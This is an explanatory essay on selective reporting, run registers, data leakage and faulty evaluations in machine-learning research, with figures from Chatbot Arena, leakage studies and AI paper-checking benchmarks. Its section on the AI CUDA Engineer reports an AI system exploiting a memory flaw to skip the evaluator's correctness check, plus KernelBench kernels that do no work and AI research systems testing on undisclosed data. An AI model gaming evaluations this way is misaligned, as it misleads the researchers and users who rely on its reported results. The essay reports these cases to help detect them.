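Companies can select too, by testing many versions of a model and publishing one score. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several private variants there and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard's section for images.

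To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes the highest of several scores. LMArena also says that any company could submit as many variants as it had capacity for.

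The size of the advantage is more doubtful. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique of the simulation, argues that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated scores were assumed to vary. The critique's own simulation of 50 identical submissions found a negligible effect.

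The best-of-n formula helps reconcile these positions. The copy that scored 1,052 had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points above their average. With nine times as many votes, the standard error would shrink to a third, and so would the expected gain, to about 7 points. If the variants differ in quality, the gain is larger, but part of it is a real improvement.

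The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, companies must confirm that a model they test before release is identical to the one they release, and Arena labels the early score as preliminary. Readers would still need to know how many variants a company tested to judge how much luck contributed to a score.

### The denominator

A complete run register lists every run a team started, whether or not it finished or gave a useful result. It shows how many tries were behind a reported success.

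In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 attempted five research tasks three times each and beat the existing baselines in only one of the 15 runs. In that run, it also outperformed the human researchers' solution. A paper about that run alone could trace every number to a recorded run, but it would give a far too optimistic impression of the agent.

A reader can also use the register to correct a result. If the team reports 88.7% and the register lists twenty runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 0.89 points, luck accounts for about 1.7 points of that score. The simplest correction is to use the average of all twenty runs.

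Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help an AI auditor detect selective reporting. They gave it 200 projects, half of which involved selecting results by their test scores. From the papers alone, the auditor caught 32% of these cases and wrongly flagged 25% of the other projects. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 67%, while wrong flags rose only to 27%.

### Reporting the whole search

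If the claim is about a method's usual performance, the team should report all the runs, with their number, mean and standard deviation. Sometimes the best of several tries is what matters, for example when a company will train ten models and use one. The team can then publish the number of tries as part of the result. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, did this in its *AI R&D Evaluation Report* with score@k, the best score in a sample of k runs.

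*Show Your Work* (2019) recommends plotting the expected best validation result against the number of tries, so that readers can compare two methods at the same search budget. Applying this analysis to one earlier experiment showed that the baselines had received too small a budget.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one. The five results in the running example, treated as validation scores, show the difference:

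| Tries | Original estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.30% | 87.30% |
| 2 | 87.75% | 87.86% |
| 3 | 87.97% | 88.13% |
| 5 | 88.18% | 88.40% |

For two tries, the unbiased estimate takes the better result from each of the ten possible pairs of runs and averages them. The original estimate also allows the same run to appear twice in a pair, which lowers the average. Neither estimate can extend the curve beyond the number of runs the team has done.

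A team can choose its best run without reporting a score inflated by luck if it tests that run on fresh data. It picks a classifier by validation score, then tests it once on pictures that played no part in the choice. If a fraction r of the variance between runs reflects lasting differences in quality, the expected real gain is r times the expected apparent gain, cₙσ. With twenty runs and r = 0.25, an apparent gain of 1.7 points would shrink to about 0.4.

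Bespoke Labs builds this separation into a benchmark for AI agents. Agents can submit as often as they like during a 24-hour run and get a validation score each time, but never see the hidden test scores. When the luck comes from the training itself, rerunning the selected method works better. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about fast training of image classifiers, measures each solution by running it 200 times. With the scatter in the running example, the mean of 200 runs would have a standard error of 0.06 points.

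Fixing a plan in advance removes many of the choices researchers could otherwise make after seeing results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists such choices, including the model version, the seeds, the number of samples, the metrics, the rules for excluding runs and the thinking time allowed in each condition. An outside timestamp can show that a plan existed before the first run. But a team could timestamp twenty plans and reveal only the one that fits the results, so whoever keeps the plans should also record how many there are.

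When several analyses are reasonable, no single plan captures the uncertainty. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes using agents to sample plausible analyses systematically and log them all, so readers can see where a published estimate falls among them. *Inference after coding agents* offers selective replay, a statistical method that detects selection by agents and corrects the results for it.

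### Which runs count

Honest researchers leave out runs all the time. A ten-second test to see whether the program starts says nothing about the method's accuracy, and a paper that averaged it in would be worse. The register should contain every run, but the team needs a rule, fixed beforehand, for which of them enter the reported result:

| Run | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|
| Quick test of the code | Leave it out of the result |
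| Crash from a full disk or power failure | Repeat it with the same seed |
| Training that fails because the method is unstable | Count it as a failure |
| Exploratory run that led to a change in the method | List it separately, and test the final method with new seeds |

Crashes need particular care because a bad method may crash more often. Suppose training breaks down in two of seven planned seeds, leaving each with a classifier at 10% accuracy. The other five average 87.3%, but the mean of all seven is 65.2%. A fair report would give both the average of the successful runs and the failure rate.

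The rule for excluding runs has to be set before anyone sees the scores, because almost any run has some feature that could justify excluding it. A researcher who sees a disk warning in a run with 86.1% accuracy may discard that run and never check for the same warning in the run with 88.4%. It helps if a program applies the rule using error codes, without access to the scores.

A register does not include runs made outside the logged system, so proving that it is complete requires independent records of every computer the team could have used. A team could try twenty seeds on a private machine and then run only the best five in the logged system. The register would contain only those five runs, all with excellent results. The operator of the logged system can prevent this by drawing the seeds after the team submits its final code, but the team can still use private runs to choose its method.

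### Recording decisions as well as runs

A run register can show that a team tested four datasets and published three, but not why it dropped the fourth. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, notes that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped. He proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check those choices. *Disclosure is not documentation* similarly distinguishes stating that AI was used from recording its role, its output and how people checked it.

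*who did the thinking*, from a network of open-source offices at the University of California (UC OSPO Network), describes software called TRACE. TRACE runs alongside an AI tool and records who proposed each approach, whether anyone had asked for it, and whether the researchers accepted, revised or rejected it. Five research projects at Berkeley have used the software.

A separate proposal with the same name, *TRACE* (2026), focuses on choices an agent makes without being asked. In its example, an agent revising a manuscript in response to reviewers also drops a citation and reorders two hypotheses. The record would list these changes so that a named researcher can accept or refuse them. An agent that drops a dataset would have to list that too.

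When checking for selective reporting, the most useful part of such an entry may be its timestamp. "Dataset 4 has too many wrong labels" is a good reason to exclude the dataset if someone wrote it before the first test, but a much weaker one if the register shows that the new method had lost on dataset 4 an hour earlier.

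## Traceable results from faulty evaluations

A team can report every run and explain every decision and still have invalid results, because the test doesn't measure what the team claims. In the earlier example of 100 test pictures that were also in the training data, the log entries would all be true, the hashes would match, and a rerun would give 87.3% again.

### 76% accuracy on random numbers

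scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls*, part of the library's documentation, has an example in which a real measurement means nothing. There are 200 cases, each with one of two labels and 10,000 features, which are the properties a classifier can use to predict the label. A program draws all the labels and features at random, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which is right about 50% of the time.

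The faulty procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the 25 features most closely related to the labels across all 200 cases.
2. Split the cases into 150 for training and 50 for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the first group and test it on the second.

The classifier gets 38 of the 50 test cases right, or 76%. Random guessing would do that well about once in 6,500 attempts. If the program splits the cases first and chooses the features from the training cases alone, accuracy is 50%.

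Over 200 cases, the correlation between a random feature and random labels is typically about 1/√200, or 0.07, in either direction. But among 10,000 random features, the best 25 have correlations stronger than about 0.21 by chance. Because these correlations span all 200 cases, including the 50 test cases, a pattern that the classifier learns in training tends to hold in the test as well, although it would disappear in new data.

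### Eight types of data leakage

Choosing features with the help of the test data is one of eight types of leakage described by Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*:

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A team tests a model on the cases it trained on |
| Preprocessing all the data together | A team copies cases from a rare group to balance the data, then splits it, so copies end up on both sides |
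| Choosing features with the test data | The random-number example |
| Duplicates | The same picture is in the training and test sets |
| Features that give away the answer | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether patients take drugs for it |
| Test data from the wrong time | A model that should predict the future trains on later data than it is tested on |
| Related cases on both sides | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets, but the claim is about new patients |
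| Unrepresentative test data | A test of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases |

Whether the last three are errors depends on what the paper claims. Testing on new images of patients who are also in the training data is fine if the paper is about monitoring those patients, but not if it is about diagnosing new ones. An automated comparison of files is therefore not enough to identify these errors.

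Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 reviews from 17 fields, and these reviews had found errors in 329 papers. By May 2024, the list on their website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't show how common leakage is, since the reviews didn't sample papers systematically. The totals are probably too low, because most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code.

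Kapoor and Narayanan then read the code themselves for 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four of these claimed that complex machine learning models did better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage that nobody could have found by reading the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan found no errors in the other eight. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the four papers. In the fourth, it fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

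### How much leakage inflates a score

Some types of leakage do far more damage than others. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made five mistakes on purpose and compared each faulty test with a correct one on the same data. The study used eight datasets and three kinds of model:

| Mistake | Average change in AUC (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Replacing a category with the average outcome of its members, including test cases | +2.42 |
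| Choosing features with the test data | +1.93 |
| Copying 20% of the test cases into the training set | +1.52 |
| Rescaling all the data together | −0.01 |
| Filling in missing values with medians from all the data | −0.11 |

The three harmful mistakes let the model learn from the test labels. For the first, Sharma used a random category with no real information. With about two cases per category, AUC rose by 5.87 points, because each test case's own label made up much of its category's average. With fifty cases per category, the increase was only 0.61 points.

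Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found much the same pattern on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling and similar preprocessing changed AUC by at most half a point, while choosing among models by their test scores added 4 points. On 14 datasets with real dates, mixing past and future data added 2.3 points on average. Researchers who split their data at random would not notice this, because both sides of the split cover the same period.

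Both studies used tabular data, so the effect sizes may differ for images or text. Preprocessing can also invalidate individual results even when its average effect is small. Three of the four faulty civil war papers had filled in missing values incorrectly or reused a dataset in which someone else had, and their main findings did not survive the correction. Filling a gap with the median passes on little information about any one case, but a more elaborate method can pass on much more.

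Leakage usually produces no error message. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* lists signs to look for, such as unusually high accuracy and a classifier that never confuses similar categories. But people are less likely to look for a mistake when they like the result. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs a coding task in which a simple mistake randomly led to either an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected.

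### The AI CUDA Engineer

Bugs in the scoring program can also make a result invalid, and AI agents sometimes find and use them. In a scoring exploit, an agent gets a high score through a flaw in the evaluation without doing the task properly.

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia graphics processors. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. The company reported that the system had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, by a median factor of 1.52, and that some operations ran at least 50 times faster.

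The evaluation program was supposed to check each kernel's output as well as its speed. But the system had found a flaw in how the program used memory, and some of its kernels used it to avoid the output check. The program then recorded these kernels as fast and correct without having verified that they were correct.

Outsiders found the fault within days. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, an X user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a bug in the code. The company's statement of 22 February, copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, acknowledges the exploit and credits a user called main_horse with finding it. The threefold slowdown is one person's measurement, and "a number of cases" does not specify how many of the 186 speed-ups were real.

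Rerunning Sakana AI's own evaluation would have reproduced the same impressive results, because the evaluation itself was flawed. A perfect record of the original runs would have matched them too. Sakana AI had also published the kernels, so outsiders could test them with other code, and those tests revealed the flaw.

The tasks came from KernelBench, whose developers have repeatedly seen such exploits. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes some kernels that do no work and others that call an existing library to do it. The lab has since made the tests stricter and published a guideline for judging whether a speed-up is plausible. A simple plausibility check uses the hardware's limits. If a task has to read 8 gigabytes from memory and the processor can read 2,000 gigabytes per second, the task takes at least 4 milliseconds. A recorded time of 1 millisecond is therefore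 impossible, much as GRIM can show that a reported mean is impossible.

### Checks that can find a faulty evaluation

To find this kind of fault, somebody has to change the evaluation, replace it or read it. The main methods have different blind spots:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure | Test labels that leak into training | Features that give away the answer |
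| Testing a trivial method | A test that is too easy to pass | Leaks that only complex models can use |
| Writing a second implementation | Bugs in the original code | A misunderstanding that both versions share |
| Having someone else keep the test data | Choices made after seeing the test answers | Duplicates and unrepresentative test data |
| Reading the code | A faulty procedure | Faults in the data |

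Shuffling the labels removes any real connection between them and the features, so a sound evaluation should give a score no better than guessing. The random-number example is in effect a shuffled-label test, and its 76% score reveals the leak. But if a team shuffled the labels only after choosing the features, the score would fall to about 50% and the leak would stay hidden.

Duplicates need the same care. Suppose there are ten equally common labels, so guessing scores 10%. If each of the 100 duplicated pictures gets the same shuffled label as its copy, a classifier that has memorised them will get all 100 right, plus about 90 of the other 900. Its score of about 19% is well above chance and would reveal the problem. If the copies' labels are shuffled separately, the score will be about 10% and the test will not detect the duplicates.

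Luo and colleagues used a related trap on AI research systems. They changed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a perfect classifier should score only about 80% or 70%. Some scores were higher. The systems had sometimes tested on part of the data, or on data they had generated, and their papers did not disclose this. Luo and colleagues did not count it as leakage, but it would still have misled readers about what the accuracy measured.

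Testing trivial methods takes little effort and can reveal flaws in an evaluation. A kernel that does nothing should fail every task, and a program that always answers "no war" should not look like a good predictor of war. When wars are rare in the data, that program can have very high accuracy, so accuracy would be the wrong measure to report.

AI has made second implementations much less work. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the code for 4,452 economics articles and then try to improve the calculations with different code or algorithms. The rerun flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. This count includes discrepancies of any size, so it doesn't mean that 78% of the articles had wrong conclusions.

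Two implementations can agree because they contain the same mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that a flawed step shared by the AI that proposes a result and the AI that checks it would pass unnoticed. Someone who reimplements the method from the paper's description, without seeing the original code, is less likely to copy a bug but may still copy a bad idea in the description.

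Outside evaluators work well in machine learning competitions, where an independent organiser withholds the test answers until the end, but in most scientific uses of machine learning the researcher has the whole dataset from the start. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", in which they argue that the training and test data are separate, that each feature is legitimate, and that the test data represent the population the claim is about. These arguments can be wrong, so a reviewer still needs the code to check them.

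Reading code exposed the leakage in the civil war papers and led to the withdrawal over leaked answers in the agent-run journal. But a paper can match its files and still rest on weak experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inspected 117 agent-written papers along with their code and logs. Only 5% of the papers by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had results that didn't match the files, but many of its experiments were too small to support much of a conclusion, for example because they used a single small dataset and a single model.

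### How well AI can find errors in policy papers

From January to April 2026, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and laws. Reading every line of code by hand is impractical at that scale, so the project's researchers needed an automated checker and a way to judge how good it was.

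In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) first wrote a codebook, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), that defines the types of error a checker should find. Their benchmark measures recall on papers that each contain one error from the codebook. Separate tests use papers with two errors or repeat the same check several times.

Recall has risen quickly. About eighteen months before the study, the first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July a version of Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of roughly 90 in a year.

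The 99% result applies to one model and to papers with a single error of a known type. Recall was lower when papers contained several errors, as many real papers do. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that the codebook covers every error. The checkers' confidence ratings were too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could safely skip.

Recall also does not measure false alarms, since a checker that flags every paper has a recall of 100%. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial statements, nine of fourteen complete tests of language models showed a severe tendency to report errors, and the false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 100%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of flagged errors that are real, with an expert's help. But they measured it for the earlier Codex 5.5, so the precision result and the 99% recall describe different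 checkers.

Suppose a checker with 99% recall also flags 20% of sound papers, and 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error. It will flag 99 of the faulty papers and 180 of the sound ones, so only about a third of the flagged papers will have a serious error. The same checker would be much more useful on a collection of mostly faulty papers.

The APE papers seem to be such a collection. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in The Economist that an AI checker found at least one severe error in 842 of the 1,000 papers and no paper free of errors. The research-checking company Refine used several AI models and a human reviewer to examine 100 papers accepted by five leading economics journals, and found a grave error in one in ten. The two checks used different methods and definitions, so their error rates can't be compared exactly, but a gap this large probably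 reflects a real difference in quality.

### Finding every number that a bug affects

Provenance rarely reveals an invalid evaluation, but it is very useful once somebody has found one. Suppose the classifier team discovers that 100 test pictures were in the new method's training set, but not in the baseline's. The team can follow the links in the record forwards from the faulty file:

1. Find every run that used this training set. There are five, one for each seed.
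2. Find every file those runs produced, including the five trained classifiers and their results.
3. Find every later run that used any of those files, such as the averaging run and a script that drew a figure. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new turns up.
4. Follow the bindings from the affected results to the numbers in the paper.

This would list every appearance of 87.3%, and also the 0.3-point lead, which a text search for "87.3" would miss. It would not list the baseline's 87.0%, so the team could leave that number unchanged.

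The record also shows how much work the team has to repeat. If the team saved every classifier's answers, it can recalculate the accuracy on the 900 unseen pictures in seconds. If it had instead used the test labels to choose features, it would have to choose the features again and retrain all five classifiers.

A list of results traced to a faulty file can include unaffected results if a run opened the file without using it in the result. It can also miss affected results if somebody did part of the work, such as the averaging, outside the recorded system.

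The same method could work across papers. Two of the four faulty civil war papers had reused a dataset with missing values already filled in. If each paper had recorded the hash of the dataset it used, anyone who found the fault in that file could have used the hash to find both papers immediately.
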